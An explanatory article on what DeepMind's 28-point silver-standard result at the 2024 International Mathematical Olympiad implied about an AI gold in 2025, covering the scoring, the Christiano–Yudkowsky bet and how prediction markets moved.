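# What the 2024 AI silver at the Mathematical Olympiad implied about gold in 2025

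## The Olympiad and the July 2024 result

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which pre-university students solve six problems with full written proofs. It began in Romania in 1959, and more than 100 countries now send teams of up to six, according to the IMO. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the contest to test mathematical reasoning because the problems are new each year and a correct answer without an argument does not count as a solution.

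On 25 July 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced that two of its programs had together solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) put the score at 28 points out of 42. That was the top of the silver range; gold began at 29. Forecasters and commentators disagreed about how strongly this result pointed to gold in July 2025. A DeepMind system did reach gold that month, with 35 points, but DeepMind had replaced the 2024 programs with a language model that worked in ordinary prose (Google DeepMind, 2025).

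### How the contest works

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, with problems P1 to P3 on the first day and P4 to P6 on the second. They have four and a half hours for each paper. They work alone with pen, ruler and compasses, and may not bring books, calculators or computers. Team leaders translate the papers so that contestants can read the problems in their own language. The problems come from four subjects: algebra, geometry, number theory (the properties of whole numbers) and combinatorics (broadly, counting and arranging things).

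The first problem of 2024 illustrates what a contestant has to do. It asks for every real number α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is divisible by n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The even integers have this property, and the hard part is proving that no other numbers do. *Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad* (Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, 2025) includes the problem and a solution.

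Adding 2 to α adds n(n + 1) to the sum, which is a multiple of n, so it is enough to check −1 < α ≤ 1. Zero has the property, but 1 fails at n = 2, where the sum is 3. For α between 0 and 1, let n be the first integer for which nα is at least 1. The earlier terms round down to 0 and the last rounds down to 1, so the sum is 1, which n does not divide because n is at least 2. A similar choice of n rules out the negative values.

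Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, under a marking scheme that the Jury (the leaders of all the teams) approves before the contest. Partial solutions can earn points. On 2024 P1, 413 of the 609 contestants earned all 7 points, 167 earned between 1 and 6, and 29 earned none. On the hardest problems, most of the points earned are partial credit. Only five contestants solved 2024 P6, but another 122 earned at least one point on it.

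The Jury sets the medal thresholds after the scores are in, so that about half of the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Giving medals to more than half takes a two-thirds majority. The gold threshold therefore depends on how the contestants did on that year's problems, and nobody knows it in advance.

The 2024 contest took place in Bath on 16 and 17 July. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024) give the medal boundaries as 29 for gold, 22 for silver and 16 for bronze. The average contestant scored about 16. One student, Shi Haojia of China, scored 42, as Dannie Peng reported in the South China Morning Post. The IMO's *Results* list 58 gold, 123 silver and 145 bronze medals among 609 contestants from 108 countries, so somewhat more than half of the contestants won a medal.

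The Jury could reasonably have set the gold threshold elsewhere. In *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026), Joseph Myers compares the Jury's past decisions with what various mechanical rules would have produced. All seven rules he tried for fixing the three medal boundaries together would have given 46 golds in 2024, which means a gold threshold above 29, though he warns that he has not checked that part of his code carefully.

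### Lean and DeepMind's two programs

Lean is a formal language for mathematics and a program that checks proofs. A statement in Lean has one exact meaning, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. IMO problems are written in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate each one before a program can work on it in Lean. This is called formalization.

AlphaProof is DeepMind's system for finding proofs in Lean. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, the method an earlier DeepMind program used to teach itself chess, shogi and Go, and it learns from the proofs it finds. In the weeks before the 2024 contest, DeepMind trained it on millions of formal problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues did not publish the full technical account, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, until November 2025.

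AlphaGeometry 2 is a separate system for plane geometry. It pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, which uses fixed rules to derive facts about a diagram. In DeepMind's earlier tests, it solved 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53% for the version before it. The 2024 geometry problem was therefore the one DeepMind's systems were most likely to solve.

### The test and the score

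Hubert and colleagues describe a protocol that they fixed in advance. The team stopped AlphaProof's main training and froze its settings before the organizers released the 2024 problems, so nobody could tune the system to them beforehand. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. During the attempt, AlphaProof adapted to the contest problems by training further on variants of them (test-time reinforcement learning).

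The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the solutions under the IMO's rules for awarding points. Gowers holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and won gold at the IMO as a student. Myers, who later wrote the analysis of medal boundaries, won gold twice and chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. Lean had verified AlphaProof's proofs before the judges assessed them, which left little room for dispute about correctness. The judges gave full points for each solved problem.

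The result was still not an official medal, which only students can win. Eric Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, joked on the Lean community forum (2024) that a silver medallist probably also has to be human and under 20.

The table lists the results from Hubert and colleagues and Google DeepMind alongside Bajnok and colleagues' count of the students who fully solved each problem.

| 2024 problem | Subject | Solved by | Time taken | Points | Students with full marks (of 609) |
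|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 | 413 |
| P2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 | 156 |
| P3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – | 0 | 8 |
| P4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 | 393 |
| P5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – | 0 | 154 |
| P6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | | **28** | |

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 2024 P4 in 19 seconds after receiving the problem in formal language, a time that excludes the translation. AlphaProof's times did not match how hard students found the problems. It needed days for 2024 P1, which two thirds of the contestants solved in a four-and-a-half-hour session that included two other problems.

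The solution to 2024 P6 drew the most attention. The problem concerns functions f on the rational numbers that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair x and y: f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function, which is 2. A full solution has to prove that no such function gives more than two values and produce one that gives exactly two, such as the whole-number part of x minus its fractional part.

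AlphaProof did both, and so solved a problem that only five students got right. But the system scored zero on 2024 P5, a puzzle about a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters, which 154 students solved. Sam Griffiths of the British team earned the same total as the system, 28, and ranked 59th, first among the silver medallists. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* shows that he got full marks on P1, P2, P4 and P5 and nothing on P3 or P6. A forecaster who took the system's silver score as a measure of general ability at the level of a strong student would have missed that the two totals came from different sets of problems.

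### Why "one point short" misleads

Google DeepMind's system scored 28 points, one short of the gold threshold of 29, and the company captioned its own graph with the phrase "nearly reaching the gold-medal threshold". The one-point gap is the wrong measure of how much the system had to improve to reach gold.

One point is a small margin for a student. Griffiths's teammate Samuel Sturge solved the same four problems completely and earned partial credit on two others, with 2 points on 2024 P3 and 1 point on 2024 P6, which brought him to 31 points and a gold medal. A single point for a useful first step on either problem would have given Griffiths a gold medal too.

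DeepMind's system did not collect marks in this way. AlphaProof either found a complete proof that Lean accepted or had no solution to hand in, and AlphaGeometry 2 likewise had to reach its conclusion. Each problem brought 7 points or 0. Even the right answer to 2024 P5, which was among the hundreds of candidates that a companion language model had generated, added nothing to the score. The possible totals were therefore multiples of 7:

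0, 7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 42.

The system scored 28, and the next score it could in practice have reached was 35. To win gold in 2024 it needed a complete solution to one more problem, and the two that remained were both in combinatorics, where it had solved nothing. About a quarter of the students had solved the easier one, 2024 P5. Only eight students had full marks on the other, 2024 P3.

The exact threshold also mattered less than it seemed to. Any gold threshold from 29 to 35 would have required a fifth complete solution. With a threshold of 30, the system would have been two points short but still one solution away from gold. In a year with a threshold of 28 or less, such as 2021, when gold began at 24, four complete solutions would have been enough. A forecaster therefore had to estimate how likely a system was to solve five problems in 2025, or four if the threshold was low, and the one-point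 gap in 2024 was almost no help with that.

The reasoning holds only for a system that scores all or nothing on each problem. A program that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose for people to grade could earn partial marks, as students do, so a one-point gap might be small for it.

### What readers of the result disagreed about

People who expected gold in 2025 and people who doubted it weighed four limits of the result differently. AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, and more than 60 hours on some according to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024), while students had nine hours for all six problems. Human experts put the problems into formal language before either program could begin, which is more help than students get from having the problems translated into their own language. A separate program that could only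 do geometry solved the geometry problem, so AlphaProof earned 21 of the 28 points. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems, and a contest with six problems from four subjects will usually include at least one combinatorics problem.

Google DeepMind also tried a third system on the 2024 problems. It was built on Gemini, the company's general language model, and worked in natural language, so nobody had to translate the problems. DeepMind wrote that the results "showed great promise" but published no score.

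## The bets and markets on a gold medal, and how they moved

By July 2024, people had been making numerical forecasts about an AI gold medal for more than three years. These forecasts roughly show how much the silver medal changed opinion, but they are hard to compare because the questions had different rules about time limits, open-source code and deadlines.

### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

Paul Christiano, who attended the 2008 IMO, works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They disagreed about the IMO in November 2021, and Christiano published their predictions in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

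Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to the time controls of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build a program that could win gold. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

Neither man had studied the matter for long. Christiano first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate the same week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said he would have to think more before naming a higher number, and Christiano later decided to treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

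They staked no money. The winner would get "epistemic credit", meaning that observers should give his judgement more weight afterwards. Christiano measured the credit in bits, where one bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to the other's. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would earn him

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn much less, because Yudkowsky also thought that outcome likely. Christiano had given it 92% and Yudkowsky 84%:

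log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

One commenter thought that even doubling Yudkowsky's weight for winning was too generous, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested raising it by about 5%. Christiano accepted that it would be reasonable not to update very much.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. A bronze or silver medal would not lead him to make this change, and he did not think Yudkowsky would deserve any credit for one. He put the chance of "bronze or silver" at maybe 20%, but said he had not thought about it carefully. DeepMind's result in July 2024 therefore did not settle the bet, and mattered to it only as evidence about the one remaining contest, in 2025.

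### The "hardest problem" in 2024

Christiano also made a forecast about a different event. He gave 4% to an AI solving the single hardest problem at one of the same four contests. He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the paper, but he committed himself to a rule in advance:

- The hardest problem is normally P6.
- It is P3 instead if P6 is a geometry problem.
- It is also P3 if P3 is combinatorics and P6 is algebra.

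In 2024 P3 was a combinatorics problem and P6 was an algebra problem, so the last condition applied and P3 counted as the hardest. AlphaProof solved P6 but not P3. Its P6 solution, the most admired, therefore did not meet Christiano's definition, even setting aside the days it took.

Fewer students fully solved 2024 P6 than 2024 P3, so a rule based on human scores would have selected P6 instead of P3. Christiano favoured combinatorics in his rule because he expected those problems to be harder for machines.

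Other commenters doubted in 2022 that any fixed rule would work. One pointed out that a program could prove 2005 P3, an inequality, in a single line if somebody had written the right tool. Christiano largely agreed. He guessed there was about a 10% chance that a three-variable inequality would be the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Together these guesses imply a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had announced for all routes combined. He kept the 4% anyway, and said it would be fair to mark him down if an AI succeeded this way.

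### What each question required

Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket all ran public questions on whether an AI would win a gold medal. On Manifold, users buy "yes" and "no" shares in an event, mostly with play money called mana, and the current price implies a probability. Polymarket works similarly, but with real money. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community estimate, without any trading.

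Soon after Christiano published the bet, a Manifold user who posts as Austin created a market on it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) is older than the bet and is about the date of a win. The Polymarket question was titled *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025* on Accrue, a site that lists such markets.

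The table compares their conditions. A dash means that the sources named here do not give the condition.

| Question | Time limit | Formal input | Open source | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | 4.5 hours for each day's three problems | Allowed; people may translate | Not required | AI built before the 2025 IMO (Christiano); capability exists by end of 2025 (Yudkowsky) | The two men |
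| Manifold, any IMO | As in the bet | As in the bet | Not required | End of 2025 | "Yes" if either man acknowledges success |
| Manifold, IMO 2025 only | 4.5 hours for each day's three problems | Allowed | Not required | Result reported by 20 August 2025 | The market's creator, from reliable publications |
| Metaculus | – | – | Required | None; forecasters give a date | Metaculus |
| Polymarket | Set by the challenge or prize | Formal in the Grand Challenge | Required by the Grand Challenge | 31 December 2025 | The IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO prize |

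In a 2025 comment on Manifold, Christiano explained how he would settle the bet. He would accept proofs in a formal language or in ordinary prose. People could translate the problems into formal language if the translation gave no meaningful help and did not supply an answer that contestants had to find. He would allow no partial credit.

He was strict about time. If a company reported a separate time for each problem, he would assume that the system had divided the session equally among the problems it had not yet solved. If a system solved P4 almost at once, for example, it would have about two and a quarter hours for each of the other two problems that day, so a solution that took three hours would not count.

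Under these rules, the 2024 result would have scored 7 points instead of 28. The human translation of the problems would have been allowed, since AlphaProof had to find the answers itself. But AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three problems, so only AlphaGeometry 2's solution to P4 would have counted.

Christiano also wanted the system fixed before anyone saw the problems. A company could not test a hundred systems and report the one that won gold, or give one system a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each. It could, however, divide its computing power among a hundred approaches within a single attempt. If the company tried less than a week after the contest, he would give it the benefit of the doubt unless there were clear signs that it had adjusted the system after a failed attempt.

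The deadline caused the longest argument. Yudkowsky had written in 2021 of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky's wording would give a company several extra months, when solutions to the 2025 problems would be widely available online. One trader on Manifold expected that by December 2025 models would have trained on those solutions, and that some company would claim to have filtered them out. The market would pay out if either man accepted such a claim. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% instead of 8% if the bet had allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

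Austin said on Manifold that the end-of-2025 deadline would stand unless Yudkowsky objected. When a trader asked Yudkowsky how he would rule on unclear cases, someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied only that he and Christiano would work out how their debate had ended and try to write it up. Traders in this market were partly betting on how the two men would interpret their 2021 debate.

The market on IMO 2025 alone avoided much of this. Its rules required a published result within about a month of the contest and barred any system that had seen the problems beforehand. They did not require the system to be finished before the contest, and some traders worried that a company could adjust its program after seeing the problems. The market's creator replied on Manifold that he wanted rules that would have counted DeepMind's silver in a market on a silver medal if the system had met the time limit.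 He knew of no way to rule out such adjustments in a closed system without also excluding a result like DeepMind's.

Polymarket's wording had a different weakness. According to Struct, a site that displays the market's data, the question would resolve to "Yes" if "any AI" won gold by the end of 2025. But the deciding sources were to be the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize, a competition for mathematical AI. The Grand Challenge required open-source code released before the contest, a rule Yudkowsky had complained about in 2021. A closed system from Google DeepMind or OpenAI could reach a gold score without winning either.

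### Forecasts before the silver medal

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides a baseline from people who had no stake in the bet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October. Some were superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate predictions, and others were experts in the subjects covered. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

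Superforecasters and domain experts forecast the year in which an AI would win gold at the IMO. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. The experts' figure is very close to Christiano's 8%. Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

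Manifold's traders were far more optimistic from the start. Early in 2022, one commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported betting the new market down from 58% to 40%, which was still five times Christiano's estimate.

The early price is weak evidence, however. One person had moved it by 18 percentage points. The same commenter thought the bet a bargain but expected it to lock up the money for years. Someone agreed in a reply that this was a problem with long-term markets, because traders can earn more on questions that resolve sooner. A price that looks wrong may therefore go uncorrected, because traders would earn too little by correcting it.

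One other person in the same discussion put the chance of gold at 30%, based on little more than intuition. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would put it above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him.

*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet made in early 2023 against Michael Vassar at even odds. Betting on AI at those odds made sense only for someone who thought gold more likely than not. The terms followed Metaculus's question but dropped the open-source condition. A commenter who wanted to exclude AI trained on earlier contest problems put the chance at 30–35%. Others thought that exclusion unreasonable, since students practise on old problems too.

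### The jump on 25 July 2024

The silver medal sharply raised the price on the main Manifold market, but the price just before the news is uncertain. Manifold marks a rise of 20% next to a comment about an online article, since retracted, which reported that DeepMind's systems had reached silver level. It marks another rise of 30% next to a comment linking to DeepMind's announcement.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong quoted a price of 69% after the announcement, probably in a comment from 23:32 UTC on 25 July that appears among the links to Christiano's post. If the two rises were in percentage points, the price started at about 19% if one rise followed the other, or about 39% if the larger rise included the smaller. Either way, traders quickly came to think gold was much more likely.

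The LessWrong commenter estimated that Yudkowsky could now expect to gain more than half a bit of credit from the bet. The calculation is simple if the market price is taken as the true probability of gold. Yudkowsky would gain one bit with probability 0.69 and lose about 0.13 bits with probability 0.31:

0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13 ≈ 0.65 bits.

This is a market's estimate of how the bet would end. The silver medal itself earned Yudkowsky nothing under Christiano's terms.

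The person who proposed the $500 bet added a note that a win now seemed very likely. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the odds of gold by 2025 had risen significantly on a Manifold market, and reminded readers of the two men's forecasts.

A companion market on Manifold, *Will an AI get bronze or silver on any International Math Olympiad*, had a deadline of the end of 2025. Its creator hesitated to count DeepMind's result, and named the manual translation into Lean as one possible reason to disqualify it. He would probably defer to Christiano or Yudkowsky if either gave an opinion. Christiano's later rules allowed human translation, but the time limit would still have disqualified the attempt.

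### From September 2024 to July 2025

The table shows the prices of the two Manifold markets over time. Most of the dates are approximate because they come from saved copies of the pages, whose dates are sometimes unreliable, and from events that traders mention in their comments. The number of traders in a market only grows, so it shows the order of the copies even where a date is doubtful.

| When | Gold at any IMO by end of 2025 | Gold at IMO 2025 only (traders) |
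|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | – |
| 25 July 2024 | 69% | – |
| September–October 2024 | About 70% | 65% (36) |
| January 2025 | 81–85% | 77% (52) |
| February 2025 | About 91% | – |
| March–May 2025, exact dates unknown | 82% | 77%, then 69% (142) |
| Late May 2025 | – | 51% (206) |
| Early July 2025 | 45% | 44% (294), later 43% (329) |

Some saved copies show the market on any IMO as resolved N/A, meaning not applicable, on 9 December. They appear to come from a separate sweepstakes version of the question. One copy on Manifold has the heading "This is a sweepstakes market!" and an invitation to trade for cash prizes. A user asked why the sweepstakes version had closed and was told on Manifold that its rules were not good enough and that the site had "sweepified" the question "in haste". The play-money market stayed open, and the two versions shared a comment thread. The N/A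 result is therefore not evidence of whether an AI won gold.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that spends longer on harder problems. Traders discussed it immediately, but the price hardly moved from its level on the day of the silver medal. One Manifold user said the market was at only 70% because of the time limit. Around then, one trader placed an order for 10,000 mana on "no" at 72%, and another placed an order of the same size on "yes" at 70%. Large orders on both sides tend to keep a price from moving. The newer market on IMO 2025 alone was at 65% on Manifold, with only 36 traders.

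The next large rise came after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. A trader on Manifold called the jump to 85% "a pretty crazy vibeshift" compared with a year before. Another objected that AlphaProof had caused the original jump and that there had been no news of it since July. The reply was that o3 had opened a second route to gold, because a language model might succeed even if AlphaProof did not.

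In February 2025, when DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGeometry 2, traders on Manifold were buying "yes" shares at 91%, the highest price in the record. The paper gave little reason to raise the probability of gold, since it described the system already used in the 2024 attempt. Some traders at first mistook the system for a newer version, then corrected themselves.

Prices fell in the spring. A study in late March found that leading language models scored below 5% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest that also demands full proofs. Traders discussed it in both markets. One wrote on Manifold that it should be "a big update" for people who expected much from language models, and others replied that the question allowed any kind of AI. Manifold's market on IMO 2025 alone had dropped to 51% by late May and stood at 44% at the start of July. The latest saved copy shows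 43%.

The main market had reached 45% by about 12 July, a few days before the contest, with about 2,900 traders. A LessWrong commenter later recalled that the odds of gold had been about 50% a week before the result was known and had dropped to around 26% because nobody had announced an attempt. The commenter did not name the market, so the lower figure is hard to check.

Traders thought gold less likely just before the 2025 contest than they had on the evening of the silver announcement. Nearly all of that day's rise had disappeared if the price before the announcement was about 39%, while roughly half of it remained if the price was about 19%.

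For "yes" to win, a company had to enter a system, finish within nine hours, solve enough problems and publish the result. A falling price could reflect doubt about any of these conditions, and the price alone doesn't show which. A trader who was sure that DeepMind could win gold might still have sold shares for fear that it would not try, or that its system would again take days.

### Why real-money markets stood lower

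Between early April and late May 2025, judging by the order of the comments, a trader on Manifold remarked that real-money markets gave gold a much lower probability than Manifold did, "30% vs 70%". A saved copy of Manifold's market on IMO 2025 alone, from about the same time, shows 69%, which agrees with the trader's figure for Manifold.

Another trader said the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI, which is a simpler explanation than people becoming more sceptical when they had money at risk. The first trader had not named a market, but Polymarket's question fits this description because a system had to satisfy the Grand Challenge or the AIMO prize.

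The two probabilities need not conflict. Suppose that the chance of a gold score was 70%, and that the real-money question required a gold score that also met the rules of the challenge or the prize. A price of 30% would then imply that traders gave a winning system a chance of

0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%

of meeting those rules. That may even have been generous, given that the companies closest to gold kept their best systems closed. The AIMO prize offered another way to a "Yes", though one Manifold trader described its problems as a level easier than the IMO's.

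Metaculus's question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* gives some support to this explanation. In a copy from October 2024, the median date among 281 forecasters was July 2026, and the middle half of the estimate ran from March 2025 to October 2028. The community therefore gave an open-source gold by the end of 2025 a probability between 25% and 50%, when Manifold's main market stood near 70%. Metaculus forecasters were not risking money, yet their estimate was also well below Manifold's.

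The Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* had no open-source condition but required the model to be available to the public. In a copy from March 2025, the median forecast was 21 November 2025, which implies a little over a 50% chance of gold by the end of that year. Only 15 people had made a forecast, so this figure carries much less weight than the others.

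## How people read the silver medal

People who explained their views after July 2024 fell roughly into three groups, though several held parts of more than one view. Some expected gold within a year. Others thought the silver was weak evidence about the next contest, because the 2024 problems had suited the machines. A third group thought neither a silver nor a gold would reveal much, since different problems are hard for machines and for people.

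### Gold within a year

Optimists pointed to 2024 P6, which AlphaProof solved and nearly every student failed to solve. They reasoned that AlphaProof could presumably learn to solve an easier problem too, and that DeepMind had a year to solve the one more problem it needed for gold.

In LessWrong's thread on the Google DeepMind result, the person who had bet $500 on gold at even odds in early 2023 described the approach as a direct extension of AlphaZero. In AlphaZero, a neural network proposes promising moves, a search explores where they lead, and the network learns from the outcome. The same loop can work for mathematics if each move is a step in a Lean proof and a win is a proof that Lean accepts. The bettor thought that what had been missing was a network that could propose sensible steps, and that language models had become good enough to do this.

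Others in the thread doubted that AlphaProof worked this way, because DeepMind's announcement was vague. One argued that the language model only translated practice problems into Lean. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, which Greg Burnham wrote in 2025 partly from a talk by a DeepMind researcher, describes a language model that first learned from Lean's main library and then improved through AlphaZero's method. The bettor's explanation was therefore broadly right, and a method that improves with practice could be expected to gain from another year of it.

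Jason Rute discussed the system in Wieser's *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), the Lean community's thread on the announcement. He was struck that its main components were standard: automatically formalized problems, search and reinforcement learning. A large team with extensive computing power had apparently made a lot of progress with known ideas. If so, DeepMind might not need a new idea to do slightly better.

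The optimists regarded the three days of computing as a temporary obstacle. In the LessWrong post, the user gjm conceded that students get far less time but expected the AI's time to improve "pretty rapidly".

DeepMind also seemed to have a strong motive to try again. According to The New York Times' *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof* (2024), DeepMind's researchers marked the result by banging a ceremonial gong, as they had for their Go program in 2016 and their chess program in 2017. Alex Davies, who helps lead the company's mathematics work, called it a "massive breakthrough". Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research, said the researchers had not solved everything and added, "We want to be perfect."

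On Manifold, one trader posted the link to DeepMind's announcement with the words "It's over". Another later wrote, "How can this not happen."

Mathematicians were also impressed, though they mostly commented on questions other than whether AI would win gold in 2025. Timothy Gowers, who judged the solutions, said in Google DeepMind's announcement that one construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". He also told The New York Times that if DeepMind could solve some hard IMO problems, a useful research tool "can't be all that far away".

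Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, quoted that remark in Wieser's thread and was less hopeful that AI would soon help with research. He argued that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough to solve every IMO problem, but not to do research. That argument is also a reason to expect gold, because a program can practise a fixed list of techniques. That evening Buzzard asked what the next challenge should be if the IMO "will be solved by this time next year".

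He wrote about the subject again in December 2024 on his blog, Xena. According to a summary on SegmentFault, a site for programmers, he thought machines might perform at gold level in 2025. He expected a new difficulty to follow, because someone would have to grade the language models' proofs.

Two commentators focused more on the kind of system that had succeeded. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, called the medal "almost gold" and the result the most important AI news of 2024 so far, partly because AlphaProof was neurosymbolic, meaning it combined neural networks with rule-based methods. Gary Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, argued that the future lay with such combinations and that generative AI like ChatGPT would "soon flame out". Anyone who accepted this argument would have expected any gold to come from a successor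 to AlphaProof rather than from a chatbot.

Some people still expected gold shortly before the 2025 contest. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a Lean forum thread from 28 June 2025, Andy Jiang predicted that Google's internal system would score at least 30 points and probably closer to 42, because of its "close-to-gold performance last year".

Ralph Furman went further in the same thread and said he would "morally" count the 2024 result as gold. He argued that any student who solved the same four problems would have picked up at least one point on the other two. Joseph Myers, who had judged the 2024 solutions with Gowers, disagreed, replying that the markers are good at refusing points for dubious claims and that partial credit on P3 and P6 is generally hard to get. Sam Griffiths, for example, scored 28 points in 2024 with no partial credit.

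### Silver as weak evidence

Paul Christiano had explained in 2022 why a silver medal would not impress him. He confidently predicted only that the hardest problems, especially those that need an idea invented for that problem, would be very hard for machines.

He thought many other IMO problems were within reach. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he wrote that P1 and P4 are often nearly mechanical and that P2 and P5 can sometimes be solved by brute force. He expected that a determined effort could solve most IMO geometry problems without AI. A program with these abilities could win a medal, and in a lucky year gold, without solving the kind of problem he had in mind. He would not have been surprised if a team won bronze one year and silver or gold the next, depending on luck.

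In a 2025 comment on Manifold, Christiano listed what he had considered more achievable for an AI:

- P1 and P4;
- geometry problems;
- inequalities in three variables;
- functional equations, which ask about functions that satisfy a given equation;
- Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions.

He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, inventive combinatorics problems. He called all this "a pretty good match for what happened last year", and estimated that the problems on his list would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

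The match is close, since Christiano's list covers 2024 P1, 2024 P6 (a functional equation) and the geometry problem. 2024 P2 fits less well because it concerns the common divisors of two sequences, though it does ask for pairs of whole numbers. Christiano had named nearly the same types in 2022, so he was not adjusting his list to fit the result.

His estimate provides a baseline for 2025. If DeepMind's systems entered, met the time limit, and could solve only the same types of problem as in 2024, their chance of gold would be 10–20%. By this reckoning, a trader who bought "yes" at 69% on the day of the announcement was mostly betting on progress during the following year.

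The silver showed that a well-funded team was working on the Olympiad and was one solution short of gold, which made gold in 2025 more likely even if every problem it solved was of an expected type. Christiano's 2022 position does not settle how much a forecast for 2025 should have changed, because he was writing about powerful AI and the credit due to Yudkowsky, not the chance of gold at the next contest. He also admitted in 2025 that, over the previous four years, public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

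A commenter in LessWrong's thread on the Google DeepMind result was more dismissive, and offered to bet a lot that the system would "fail on almost any combinatorics problem at the moment". The commenter thought the problems it had solved suited a machine that could work through small cases, find a pattern and test it with far more computing power than older programs had. Combinatorics seemed to the commenter to require more invention, which they doubted extra computing power would supply.

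Another commenter replied by quoting Po-Shen Loh, who had coached the United States team for ten years. Loh wrote that during problem selection, the national coaches search old contests and reject any proposal that resembles an earlier problem. He concluded that the result was quite different from a language model passing a standardized test by matching patterns. The sceptic replied that old methods can still solve new problems, which is close to Buzzard's remark about a short list of techniques.

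The sceptic's forecast was less bold than it sounded, because DeepMind had already reported solving neither combinatorics problem, and the words "at the moment" left open what a system might do in 2025. The sceptic also claimed that DeepMind had exaggerated an earlier result in competitive programming. Someone asked for a link, but none appears in the thread.

When a trader on Manifold asked how AI could fail to win gold, someone replied with three possibilities. The problems might be unusually hard for the model, the computation might be difficult to fit into the four and a half hours allowed for three problems, or DeepMind might decide that another attempt was not worth the cost.

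The last possibility became more prominent as the contest approached. Patrick Massot reported in Jiang's thread that the AlphaProof team said it was not interested in competing in 2025, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot added that this could be a bluff. Kelly Davis thought DeepMind had good reason to enter, because it planned to publish an article on AlphaProof in July and a gold medal just before would be excellent publicity. Both accounts were second-hand, but Massot's weakens the optimists' argument about motive, because the silver had raised expectations so high that DeepMind had less to gain and more to lose from a second attempt.

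Buzzard worried in the same thread that nobody knew which companies would enter, or which would keep quiet if they did badly. If July passed without an announcement, forecasters could not tell whether a system had failed or never entered.

### Medal colour as a poor measure

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham set out the third view in an essay for Epoch AI (2025), a research organization that studies AI trends. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold but only a 5% chance of impressing people with its creativity.

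These two figures show how little he thought a gold medal would reveal. Even if every creative performance also won gold, the chance that a gold-winning AlphaProof had shown creativity would be at most

0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 7%.

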